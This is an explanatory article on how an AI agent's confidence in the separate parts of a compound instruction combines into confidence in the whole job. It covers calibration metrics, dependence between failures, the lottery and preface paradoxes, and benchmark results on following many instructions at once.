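# How Confidence Should Aggregate Across the Parts of a Compound Instruction

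## What a compound instruction is and what confidence in it means

A compound instruction is a request with two or more parts, each of which can succeed or fail. For example, "Export last year's sales table, remove the duplicate rows, compute monthly totals, draw a chart of them and email it to the team" has five parts. People now give requests like this to AI agents, which are language models that can open files, run code and send messages as well as write text. They usually want every part done. If the agent never sends the email, even a perfect chart is of little use. If it sends the chart without having removed the duplicates, it may do harm, because people will act on the wrong totals.

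Each part is a sub-goal with its own test of success, such as whether the table exported or whether the duplicates are gone. Joint success means that all five tests pass. Confidence in joint success is usually lower than confidence in any one part. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each part has about a 59% chance of completing all five if the parts are independent (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). The parts of real tasks are seldom independent, so the true figure may be higher or lower.

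### The forms a compound instruction takes

The parts of a request can be combined in several ways. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) sorts these combinations into a few types to build ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 test instructions for language models. These types fit the sales request well.

In an And composition, the output has to meet several requirements at once, in no particular order. For example, the chart needs a title, labelled axes and a size that fits on one page. A Chain is a sequence of tasks in which a later task may depend on the output of an earlier one. The whole sales request is a Chain, since the totals come from the cleaned table and the chart comes from the totals. A Selection uses a condition to choose between branches, as in "if any month fell below target, email the finance director; otherwise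 email the team". A model can fail a Selection by taking the wrong branch or by carrying out the right one badly. These forms can nest, so the charting step of the sales Chain might contain the And requirements, and the emailing step might contain the Selection.

To see whether the types match what people ask for, Wen and colleagues hand-sorted 300 everyday requests and 300 business or research requests from a chat service with over a million daily users. The types covered everything they found. Everyday requests mostly had simple structures, while Selections and nesting appeared in the professional ones.

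### Credit for the whole and credit for the parts

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) scores models in two ways. Each instruction gets s = 1 if the output satisfies it and s = 0 if it doesn't. Prompt-level accuracy multiplies the s values within each request, so one missed instruction gives the whole request a 0, and then averages over requests. Instruction-level accuracy averages all the s values directly. *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for command-line agents, uses a strict score like prompt-level accuracy alongside a weighted one. In the weighted score, each check has a weight w and a score s between 0 and 1, and the task earns the sum of w × s divided by the sum of w.

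The two kinds of score can be far apart. OSWorld 2.0 is a set of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim across several applications. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at a 77.9% partial score but only 41.7% of tasks fully complete, on a modified version of the tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, charts the strict score, which requires every checkpoint in a task to pass. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) gives a good reason for wanting the partial score too, because a strict score assigns the same zero to an agent that got nowhere and to one that did most of the work but skipped a final check. The team expecting an email needs the strict score, while a colleague who will take over a half-finished job cares about the partial one.

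Dependence between parts makes partial credit harder to define. Suppose the agent skips removing the duplicates and then does the rest correctly on the dirty table. If a grader checks each step only against the input that step received, the agent passes four of five steps and earns 80%. Wen and colleagues use a stricter rule for Chains, under which a task fails if it depends on one that failed. Under that rule only the export counts, and the agent earns 20%. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to web agents. It arranges the criteria for each task in a dependency graph and counts a criterion as failed if one it depends on has failed.

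Some evidence suggests that the stricter rule is closer to what people mean by success. Wen and colleagues compared automatic scores with human preferences between pairs of responses and found that the dependency rule modestly increased agreement, from 57.4% to 61.4%.

The choice of rule also changes what a statement of confidence means. "90% sure that the chart is right" could mean that the chart accurately shows the totals, even if the totals are wrong, or that it shows the company's actual sales. Most readers would assume the second.

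### Calibration, discrimination and coherence

Confidence here means the probability assigned to an outcome, such as 80% for "the duplicates are gone". It is calibrated if it matches how often outcomes occur, so that about 80% of the outcomes given 80% happen. Calibration on the parts does not guarantee calibration on the whole. Suppose an assistant handles 100 five-part sales requests, and each time gives 90% to each part and 90% to the complete job. If each part goes right in 90 of the requests but all five go right together in only 70, the assistant's confidence is calibrated for each part but 20 points too high for the complete job.

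Now suppose the assistant gives the complete job 70% confidence every time. Its confidence in the whole is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help someone with time to check only ten charts before a meeting choose which ten to open. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) use a constant predictor like this one to argue that calibration alone is too weak a standard. They add that calibration is always relative to a particular set of questions. Suppose 45 of 50 short requests succeeded, but only 25 of 50 long ones did. The constant 70% was right on average, but 20 points too low for the short requests and 20 points too high for the long ones.

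An assistant that gave 90% to the short requests and 50% to the long ones would be just as well calibrated and far more useful, because it would have better discrimination, meaning its confidence would better separate successes from failures. An assistant can also have good discrimination without being calibrated. If it gave every success 60% and every failure 50%, the numbers would be badly off as probabilities but would sort the requests perfectly.

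Researchers mostly summarize these properties with three metrics:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share that turned out right in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight.
- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and both calibration and discrimination improve it.
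- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly picked success has higher confidence than a randomly picked failure, with ties counting half. Pure guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

For the 100 requests above, the metrics come out as follows.

| Confidence in the complete job | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
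| 90% for short requests, 50% for long ones | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 60% for every success, 50% for every failure | 0.43 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

ECE alone does not distinguish the constant 70% from the assistant that separates short jobs from long ones. It also ranks the perfect sorter last, although that assistant's fault is the easiest to repair. Anyone with a record of past results could read its 60% as "yes" and its 50% as "no", whereas relabelling cannot make the constant 70% separate successes from failures.

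In practice, a model's confidence can come close to the constant predictor. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared models' stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers, on 842 questions that the models answered correctly 28% of the time. Stated confidence had the better ECE, 0.037 against 0.070, largely because it stayed near the 28% base rate. Agreement among samples separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well on the paper's measure, and it had the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. The models were small ones from the Qwen2.5 family, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems, but a low ECE can mislead in this way with a model of any size.

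Stated probabilities are coherent if they could all come from one probability distribution. An assistant that gives 70% to "everything is done" and 50% to "something is missing" is incoherent, because the two must add up to 100%. It is also incoherent to give the complete job a higher probability than the chart alone. A user can catch these errors without opening the spreadsheet. But coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. Giving 99% to each part and 97% to the whole is coherent even if half the jobs fail.

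Matta and colleagues tested the adding-up requirement on 1,500 factual questions with a Qwen reasoning model. They sampled 16 answers to each question, had the model state its confidence in each, and added up the confidences for answers that differed in meaning. Only one of those answers can be right, so the sum should be 1. On average, the sum was off by about 5, which means the model rated several incompatible answers as nearly certain.

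### Three ways to read confidence from a model

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model to state a probability in words or digits. This is called verbalized confidence, and it works even when the user can see only the model's text. Its best-known fault is that the stated probabilities tend to be too high. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, 13,121 of 15,000 confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 were 90 or above. The researchers also offered the models a bet on the same questions, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one, and zero for passing. The models passed in more than a quarter of the cases where their stated confidence was 90 or above. Across questions, stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether the model passed or answered.

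In Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, models answered a question and rated their confidence, then later chose between giving that answer to a user and saying "I don't know". In nearly every combination of model and test, the rating predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. This suggests that a stated 90% is mainly a sign that the model will stand by its answer. That has some value, but a user who reads it as a 90% chance of a correct chart is reading too much into it.

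Confidence can also come from token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. One can use the probability of the answer's own tokens, or show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". In Kumaran's tests on multiple-choice questions, adjusted token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than verbal ratings did for models without a reasoning phase. The AUROCs were 0.62 to 0.80 for adjusted token probabilities and 0.53 to 0.65 for ratings on a labelled scale.

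However, many commercial models do not expose these probabilities. The probabilities also apply to exact wording, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different answers. Another problem arises with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same model with its reasoning mode on and off. A higher answer probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off, but an error with reasoning on. Perhaps the working has already settled the answer before the final tokens appear, though that would explain a weak signal better than a reversed one.

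The remaining method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how many answers agree. If eight of ten agree, sampling-based confidence is 80%. This relies on a model giving varying answers when it has no firm one, so it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error, meaning that the model's default answer is wrong and all 15 further samples agree with it in meaning. Counting votes then gives 100% confidence in a wrong answer. Althoubi found that reasoning makes matching mistakes more common. On one set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the same model coincided 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off, and the rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, but it made agreement weaker evidence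 that an answer is correct.

All of these experiments used questions with a single right answer, which the sales request doesn't have. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that two different database queries can return the same table, while the same call can return different results once the environment has changed. Whether two runs use the same wording therefore shows little about whether they have the same effect. Sampling whole runs also takes more computation the longer the job is. Because the last step is an email, ten sampled runs would send the team ten charts unless they ran in a copy of the environment or stopped before sending. Asking the model for its confidence avoids the duplicate emails, but confidence in an action is partly a prediction about things outside the model, such as whether the mail server will accept the attachment.

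Even if an agent has a usable probability for each of the five parts, three questions remain. How should those probabilities combine into one for the whole job, when the chart depends on the totals and the totals depend on the cleaned table? Do the probabilities that models state combine in that way? If the agent finishes the chart but the email never goes out, what should it report to the person who asked?

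## How probabilities of parts combine into a probability of the whole

Suppose again that an agent has a 90% chance of success on each of the five parts of the sales request. Each 90% is a marginal probability, meaning the chance that one part succeeds, counting all runs, whether or not the other parts succeed. The chance that the whole job succeeds depends both on these marginal probabilities and on whether failures tend to fall in the same runs or in different ones. Here it can be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

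### The independence product and the limits around it

If the parts are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of failure in the others, their probabilities multiply. Out of 100 runs, about 90 export the table correctly. Nine in ten of those also remove the duplicates, which leaves 81. The remaining parts reduce the count to 73, then 66, then 59. This is the 59% given earlier, called the independence product.

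Joint success has limits even if nobody knows how the parts depend on each other. In 100 runs each part fails 10 times, which makes 50 failures in all. At worst, every failure lands in a run of its own, so the failures spoil 50 runs and leave 50 clean. At best, the same 10 runs contain all 50 failures and the other 90 are clean. These limits are the Fréchet bounds. For n parts with marginal probabilities p₁ to pₙ, they are:

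max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all parts succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The upper limit is the probability of the least likely part. The lower limit is less obvious, and it gives another test of coherence. If an agent gives 90% to each of the five parts, giving 40% to the whole job is as incoherent as giving it 95%, because no pattern of failures could produce either set of probabilities.

The average number of completed parts is 4.5 out of five in all of these cases, so the average partial score is 90% in each. An agent with that score might finish the whole job half the time, or nine times in ten.

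All the parts also have to succeed in the same run. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, point out that one run may solve the first subproblem and another run the second, while neither solves both. If the agent does the whole sales job twice and all the parts are independent, there is a 95% chance that every part comes out right at least once, but only an 83% chance that at least one run gets all five right. Anyone who counts a part as solved because some run got it right, and then combines the results across parts, will overrate the agent.

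### Failures with a shared cause

Assuming that the parts succeed or fail independently is strange when one agent does them all from a single reading of the request. If the agent takes "last year" to mean the last financial year when the user meant the calendar year, every part goes wrong together, including the email, which carries the wrong chart.

Suppose this misreading happens in 5% of runs and sinks all five parts, and the parts are otherwise independent. Each part still succeeds 90% of the time overall, so in the other 95% of runs it must succeed with probability 0.9 / 0.95 ≈ 0.947. The chance that all five succeed in those runs is 0.947^5 ≈ 0.763. To get the overall figure, weight each group of runs by its share:

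0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 0.763 ≈ 0.72

This is the law of total probability: split the possibilities into cases that don't overlap, find the chance of success in each, and average them, weighting each by how likely the case is. The chance that every part succeeds has risen from 59% to 72%, although each part's own chance of success hasn't changed, because half of each part's failures now happen in the same few runs, so fewer runs contain a failure.

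With only two parts, the mechanism fits in one line. The chance that something goes wrong is 10% plus 10%, minus the chance that both parts go wrong, because simple addition counts the runs with two failures twice. The more the failures overlap, the more there is to subtract. Lin and colleagues write the same relationship in terms of the correlation ρ between the two outcomes, which is 0 if the parts are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together:

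P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If each part has a 0.9 probability of success and their correlation is 0.3, the probability that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.837. In the misreading example, any two parts have a correlation of about 0.47, and both succeed about 85% of the time.

The formula also shows that when the parts are reliable, dependence can raise joint success more than it can lower it. Two parts at 90% can have a correlation as high as 1 but no lower than about −0.11, where they never fail together and joint success is at its minimum of 80%. With five such parts, joint success can be up to 31 points above the independence product but only 9 points below it.

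With more than two parts, knowing each part's probability and the correlation of every pair is not enough to determine the probability that all the parts succeed. Suppose two parts succeed or fail on separate fair coin tosses, and a third succeeds exactly when the first two have the same outcome. Any two of these parts are independent, so all the correlations are zero, and multiplying the three probabilities gives 1/8. But all three succeed whenever the first two do, which is 1/4 of the time. If the third part instead succeeds exactly when the first two have different outcomes, the correlations are still zero, but the three parts can never all succeed.

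### Multiplying conditional probabilities

There is a product that gives the right answer under any dependence. It uses conditional probabilities, each of which is the chance that a part succeeds given that all the earlier ones did:

P(all five) = P(export works) × P(duplicates removed, given export) × P(totals right, given both) × …

This is the chain rule. In the misreading example, the export succeeds with probability 0.9. If it has succeeded, the agent can't have misread the request, since a misreading would have made the export fail too. Each later part then succeeds with probability 0.947, so the probability that all five parts succeed is 0.9 × 0.947^4 ≈ 0.72, which matches the earlier answer.

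The independence product came out too low because it used 90% for the later parts. That 90% is an average over all runs, including those that had already failed because of the misreading. Runs that succeeded on the earlier parts do better than average on the later ones. The independence product is too low whenever success on one part makes success on the next more likely, that is, whenever the conditional probabilities are higher than the marginal ones.

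If "90% for each part" means "90%, given that every earlier part is right", then multiplying gives exactly the right answer, 0.59, whether or not the parts are independent. Liu and colleagues use the chain rule in this way to analyse agents that check each intermediate result, and retry rejected ones, before building on it. If every correct state leads to a correct next state with probability at least p, the chance of a fully correct run of n steps is at least pⁿ, however the steps depend on each other.

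Using the wrong kind of probability can produce a large error. Suppose each of five parts has a 90% chance of success if all earlier parts succeeded, and a part counts as failed if an earlier one failed, as under the dependency rule that ComplexBench applies to Chains. The marginal probabilities are then 90%, 81%, 73%, 66% and 59%. The last figure, for the email, is already the probability that all five parts succeed, because the email can only count as right if everything before it was right. Multiplying the five marginal probabilities gives 21%, which is far too low because it counts the risk of a bad export five times.

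### Calibrated steps can give a miscalibrated product

Dependence between steps still matters when each step's confidence is calibrated. Lin and colleagues prove that the product of calibrated step confidences can be miscalibrated. They assume that a run succeeds exactly when every step succeeds, so their result does not cover agents that repair their mistakes later.

The proof uses a coin. An agent takes two steps, and both succeed if the coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that always states 50% is perfectly calibrated on both. The product is 25%, but the whole run succeeds 50% of the time. If the second step instead succeeds on tails, 50% is still perfectly calibrated for each step and the product is still 25%, but no run succeeds. The product can therefore be too low or too high, and the error can't be detected from either step's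 record alone.

The paper's second proposition bounds the difference between the product of the steps' marginal probabilities and the probability that all steps succeed. Let pₖ be the marginal probability that step k succeeds, and qₖ the probability that it succeeds given that all earlier steps did. By the chain rule, the probability that all steps succeed is the product of the qₖ, whereas assuming independence gives the product of the pₖ. Replacing one factor at a time turns one product into the other. Each replacement changes the result by at most |qₖ − pₖ|, because the other factors are probabilities and so are at most 1. The total error is therefore at most the sum of |qₖ − pₖ| over all steps.

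In the misreading example, the first step has no gap, and each of the other four has a gap of about 0.047. The bound is the sum of these gaps, 0.19, while the actual error is 0.13.

Lin and colleagues also show what determines each gap. Let Rₖ₋₁ be the chance that every step before step k succeeded, and let ρₖ be the correlation between success at step k and a clean record so far. Then:

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) / Rₖ₋₁)

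The correlation at each step is between success on that step and success on all the earlier steps. It is an ordinary correlation between two steps only at step 2, where there is just one earlier step. If it is zero at every step, the independence product is exactly right. If it is never negative, the independence product is never too high.

The last square root makes long jobs difficult. It is about 0.33 when 90% of runs are still clean, 1 when half are, and 3 when a tenth are, so a correlation too weak to matter at the second step can produce a large gap at the twentieth. The bound soon stops being useful for the same reason. In a 20-step example with a 90% chance of success at each step, Lin and colleagues calculate that a constant correlation of about 0.13 pushes the bound above 1, which is already the largest possible error in a probability. The bound's inputs also get harder to measure,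 since only about one run in seven reaches the last step of that example clean. For long jobs with plenty of past results, Lin and colleagues suggest fitting a model of whole-run success directly.

### The confidence stated in a run is not a marginal probability

These results concern p, the success rate of a step across all runs. An agent instead gives its confidence that the step will succeed in the current run, based on what it has seen so far. If the agent is calibrated, these confidences average to p, but any one of them can be far from p.

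Suppose an instruction has five parts, and half of all sales tables are tidy and half are messy. The agent states 98% for each part on tidy tables and 82% on messy ones, and both figures are accurate. Multiplying across the five parts gives 0.90 for a tidy table and 0.37 for a messy one. If the parts are independent once the kind of table is known, those products are correct, and they average 0.64. Averaged over all tables, each part's marginal probability is 90%, and multiplying the marginals gives 0.59, which is wrong for both kinds of table and too low on average. An agent that notices which kind of table it has can account for dependence that the marginal probabilities miss.

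An agent can be perfectly calibrated on each step and still notice nothing, as in the coin example. Lin and colleagues can bound the average error of a product of stated confidences, but only by adding a term for how the confidences vary together over a run. They leave open what would make the product itself calibrated.

Stated confidence is often inflated as well, which raises the product. In the misreading example, suppose the agent states 97% for each part when the truth is 90%. The product is then 0.86, while the true probability of joint success is 0.72. Inflation raises the product by 0.27, from 0.59 to 0.86, while ignoring dependence lowers it by 0.13. Ignoring positive dependence can only make the product too low, so a product that is far too high suggests inflated confidence in the parts. Lin and colleagues found that inflation was the larger effect in one of their experiments.

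The two errors can also cancel. If the agent stated just under 94% for each part, the product would be the correct 0.72, even though each stated confidence was almost four points too high. Accurate confidence on whole jobs is therefore weak evidence that the confidence in each part is accurate. The errors would also stop cancelling if the job had more parts or a different shared risk.

### What counts as a successful step

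This assumes that each step has a clear test of success, but more than one test can be reasonable. Suppose the agent removes duplicates by deleting every row with a repeated customer name, then saves the result over the only copy of the table. No duplicates remain, so the step has met its local goal. But some of the deleted rows were real repeat purchases, so nobody can compute correct totals anymore.

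Lin and colleagues contrast such local tests with a survival test, which a step passes only if the run can still succeed after it. The careless deletion passes the local test but fails the survival test. In the version of their coin example where the second step succeeds on tails, a successful first step guarantees that the second will fail, so no run can succeed. The first step therefore never passes the survival test, and a confidence of 50% in it is no longer calibrated.

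The conclusion that survival tests remove the problem with multiplying seems too strong, because the problem remains in the version of the example where both steps succeed on heads. Each step passes the survival test half the time, so the product is still 25%, but the probability that both succeed is still 50%. Getting the right answer also requires conditioning each step's probability on the results of earlier steps. If the first step survived, the second is certain to survive, so the joint probability is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

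Survival tests are also hard to apply during a run. It is easy to check whether duplicates remain in a table, but judging whether the job can still succeed requires knowing about the repeat purchases and the missing backup. That judgment is close to what the confidence estimate was meant to provide.

### Jobs with branches

Selections need different arithmetic, because only one branch has to succeed. Take the earlier choice between emailing the finance director, if any month fell below target, and emailing the team. Suppose some month falls below target in 30% of years. In those years the agent picks the right branch 90% of the time and then sends the email correctly 90% of the time, for an overall 81%. In the other years it picks the right branch 98% of the time and sends the email correctly 95% of the time, for 93%. The law of total probability gives:

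0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.93 ≈ 0.89

Multiplying the success rates of the two branches gives about 0.75, which is the chance of getting both emails right, but the user didn't ask for both.

The weights must come from the sales figures, not from how often the agent takes each branch. An agent that never notices a bad month always emails the team. If 95% of those emails are sent successfully, weighting by the agent's own branches gives a success rate of 0.95. But the agent fails in the 30% of years that have a bad month, so its actual success rate is 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 0.67.

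In a longer job, the branch average replaces one factor in the chain rule, and every number in it is conditional on the earlier parts having succeeded. The average goes out of date during the run, because once the agent has correct totals, it can see whether any month fell below target. Its confidence should then move from 89% to either 81% or 93%.

### Why "probably A" and "probably B" do not give "probably A and B"

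Most people don't attach numbers to the parts of a job. They say that the export probably worked and the totals are probably right. It doesn't follow that both are probably right. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) treats "probably" as a probability of at least 0.5 and includes this inference among the invalid patterns it uses to test language models. If each part has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that both are is 36% under independence, and could be as low as 20%. The reverse inference is valid, so if it is probable that both parts are right, each one is probably right.

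Even with a stricter threshold for "probably", the whole can fall short when every part meets it. If the threshold is 90%, two independent parts at exactly 90% have a joint probability of only 81%. More parts can be combined if each is well above the threshold, but for any threshold below 100%, the whole eventually falls short if the list is long enough.

Philosophers treat this problem as one about belief. Silva's *The Lockean Thesis* discusses the view that it is rational to believe something exactly when it is rational to be sufficiently confident of it. There is little agreement about how much confidence is sufficient, except that the level lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1. This view conflicts with the equally plausible-sounding view that anyone who rationally believes A and rationally believes B may also believe "A and B".

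Henry Kyburg made the clash vivid with a lottery. A fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize. The chance that ticket 1 loses is 0.999999, which is surely enough to believe that it will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. Conjoin all those beliefs and the result is that no ticket will win, although everyone knows that one will. Wheeler, in *Two puzzles concerning measures of uncertainty and the positive Boolean connectives*, sets out the three principles that produce the contradiction:

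- It is rational to accept what is very likely true.
- It is not rational to accept something you know to be inconsistent.
- If it is rational to accept A and rational to accept B, it is rational to accept "A and B".

Kyburg gave up the last of these, and in *Conjunctivitis* (1970) joked that insisting on it everywhere was a kind of disease.

The lottery is an extreme case because exactly one of the million beliefs must be false. In the earlier terms, each failure occurs in a separate run, and the chance that all the beliefs are true is zero, its lower limit. The preface paradox is closer to ordinary work. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, recalls finding it as a graduate student in 1964, in the preface of a mathematics textbook. The textbook's author had checked and believed every statement in the book, yet wrote in the preface that errors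 must remain. These beliefs are inconsistent together, but any sensible person who writes a long book holds them. A mistake isn't guaranteed, but if a book has 1,000 independent statements, each 99.9% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only about 37%.

Wheeler gives an everyday example. A passenger believes that this flight will land safely, with good reason, because the yearly odds of dying on a US plane trip were about 1 in 350,000. The passenger also believes that somebody will die in an accident on a US airline in the coming year. Neither belief is foolish, although the second would have been false for 2002, when there were no such deaths.

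One reply is to follow Kyburg and stop conjoining beliefs freely. Silva notes that this response is common and illustrates its appeal with twelve independent claims, each 90% probable, whose joint probability is about 28%. Anyone required to believe the conjunction would have to believe something they could see was much more likely false than true. But people constantly need to reason from several beliefs at once, and a rule that never let them do so would be crippling.

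Another reply denies that high probability is enough for belief. According to Wheeler, orthodox Bayesians mostly take this route, dropping the notion of accepting uncertain claims and reasoning only with probabilities. One can also keep belief but reserve it for certainties. Kyburg objected that this would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world. His objection is strong in everyday life but weaker for an agent that can report a probability.

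Others have proposed a compromise in which high probability justifies belief unless a special condition defeats it, as one presumably would for lottery tickets. Douven and Williamson (2006), in *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox*, argue that a broad class of these proposals fails, because once the conditions are spelled out, only probability 1 is sure to justify belief. The debate is still open, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes the leading accounts of how belief relates to degrees of confidence as elegant but incompatible.

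For compound instructions, the most useful reply is Makinson's own, which allows conjunction but keeps track of the risk of error it adds. The chance that a conjunction is false is at most the sum of the chances that its parts are false, a result that goes back to George Boole in 1854. Makinson calls conjunction a "lossy" rule, by analogy with image compression, because each use loses a little and the loss has a known limit. Conjoining a few beliefs that are all well above the required standard is safe, but conjoining many that barely meet it is unsafe. For five parts at 90% each, the chance that the conjunction is false can reach 5 × 10% = 50%, which again gives the lower Fréchet bound of 50% for the chance that it is true.

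### A list of parts each marked "likely done"

Suppose the agent returns the sales request as a checklist, with "likely done" beside all five parts. If "likely" means 90%, the reader can infer only that the whole job has between a 50% and a 90% chance of being done. With a longer list, that range would be wider.

| Parts, each at 90% | Lowest possible joint success | If independent | Highest possible joint success |
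|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 0% | 12% | 90% |

If an instruction has ten independent parts and each has a 90% chance of success, the chance of at least one failure is 65%. The agent could therefore correctly mark each part "likely done" and add that something is probably wrong. These statements are consistent, though a user might think they contradict each other. A textbook author can likewise honestly believe each claim in the book and still expect an error somewhere.

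To call the whole five-part job 90% likely to succeed, the agent needs more than 90% confidence in each part. If the parts are independent, 97.9% each is enough. With no assumption about dependence, Boole's rule requires 98%. The two figures are close because they differ only in how they count runs with more than one failure, which are rare when the parts are independent and each is unlikely to fail. At high confidence, a guarantee that holds under any dependence therefore requires only slightly more confidence in each part. At 90% each, the gap is wider, with a guarantee of 50% compared with about 59% under independence.

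Makinson describes a few options for a textbook author who admits to errors. The sensible one is to keep rechecking for as long as the effort is bearable, since withdrawing the admission would be overconfident and cutting every doubtful statement would leave little of the book. An agent can also keep rechecking, but the checklist doesn't show where a check would help most. In the misreading example, it has a line for the chart but none for the misreading. Asking "Do you mean the calendar year?" would remove the 5% risk that all five parts share and raise joint success from 72% to 76%. Eliminating every other source of failure in the chart would raise it by about the same amount.

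## How often models satisfy several requirements at once

The easiest compound instructions to study are And compositions whose parts a program can check. For example, a short script can check whether a chart caption has exactly 40 words, has three sentences, and leaves out the word "growth". Researchers can then add requirements one at a time and test whether models satisfy all of them as often as the independence product predicts.

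To calculate the product, a researcher needs a success rate for each requirement. The researcher can measure each rate by giving the model that requirement alone or in a request with others. If the other requirements make each one harder to meet, the second rate is lower. This drop is called the load effect, and it can make the product of the rates measured alone much too high.

### Rates measured alone and in company

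Harada and colleagues designed two benchmarks that separate the number of instructions from the difficulty of the task. ManyIFEval has 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about sleeping well, each with between one and ten instructions. The instructions come from a pool of 15, including "at least 400 words", "exactly 2 bullet points" and a ban on commas. StyleMBPP does the same with 500 short Python problems and up to six style rules. The same tasks appear at every count, and the researchers left out combinations that conflict, so harder topics or impossible requests can't explain a failure on ten instructions.

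Programs grade every instruction. When GPT-4o graded the ten-instruction requests instead, it judged that 66% of them had been satisfied, compared with 21% for the programs.

For six models, Harada and colleagues multiplied the success rates of the individual instructions and compared the product with the actual joint success rate on held-out requests. With rates measured for each instruction alone, the product was off by an average of 0.21 at five instructions and 0.34 at ten. With rates measured alongside other instructions, it was off by 0.04 and 0.02. The pattern was similar on StyleMBPP, where the errors at three and six instructions were 0.15 and 0.31 for rates measured alone, and 0.05 and 0.01 for rates measured alongside other instructions.

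The product of solo rates was too high. A cruder version of the calculation, which raises each model's average rate to the tenth power, shows the direction:

| Model, ten instructions | Average rate alone | Tenth power | Average rate in company | Tenth power | Actual joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 60% | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 54% | 85% | 20% | 21% |
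| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 39% | 74% | 5% | 4% |

GPT-4o's average rate fell from 94% to 85%, which cut its predicted chance of following ten instructions at once from 54% to 20%.

The load effect was much larger than any positive dependence between instructions, and dependence explained little once the rates included the load effect. The error of 0.02 at ten instructions makes the match look slightly better than it is, because three of the six models satisfied all ten in 4% of cases or fewer, and large errors are unlikely when rates are that close to zero. But low rates don't explain the close match for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

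The product of each instruction's success rate, measured when the instructions are given together, is a good test of independence but not much use as a forecast, because anyone who has measured each instruction alongside nine others has also seen how often all ten succeeded. Harada and colleagues instead fitted a logistic regression that uses only the number of instructions. Trained on requests with up to nine instructions, it predicted joint success at ten to within 0.03 on average. Trained only on requests with up to five, it missed by 0.15, so extrapolating far beyond the measured counts is still risky.

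### Why a requirement gets harder in company

In StyleMBPP, adding other rules reduced compliance most for the rule limiting each line of code to 79 characters. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time when it was the only rule and 20% of the time alongside the other five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 97% to 2%. The rates at which the two models followed all six rules could therefore be no higher than 20% and 2%, and were 13% and 1%.

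A likely cause is that the other rules add text. One asks for the MIT License notice, and another asks for a description of every function. Each adds lines that might run over, and one long line is enough to fail. If so, the model breaks the rule because the other requirements have changed the text it applies to, rather than from failing to retain or attend to it. GPT-4o showed no such collapse. Its average rate was 93% on one rule and 94% on six, and it satisfied all six 68% of the time.

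Averaging would hide the rule responsible for the low joint success. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed 82% of the six rules on average, and 82% to the sixth power is 30%, more than twice its actual joint success. The product of unequal rates is always lower than their average raised to the number of rates. The cruder calculation in the table above has the same fault, but the error is small when the rates are close together.

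*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) removes this kind of interaction almost completely. The task was to rewrite a meaningless text while following a list of rules, each of which replaced one word with another. No rule changes how hard another is to apply, and each word has exactly one right outcome, which a program computes. Over 2,958 requests, GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of its replacements correctly. At the highest density of words to replace, it could follow only about half as many. Requirements therefore interfere with each other even when they are unrelated.

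At a 95% success rate per replacement, a model would get all 37 replacements right only about 15% of the time, if each of the 37 rules applied once and failures were independent.

Kutomanov reviews IFScale, a benchmark that asks for a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When all 500 were required, the best of 20 models included 68% of them, and most errors at high counts were omissions. The same review describes a test of five models with 10 to 160 rules. By 80 rules, almost no answers followed every rule. The number of rules made more difference than the format of the list or its place in the prompt.

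### Whether the failures are independent

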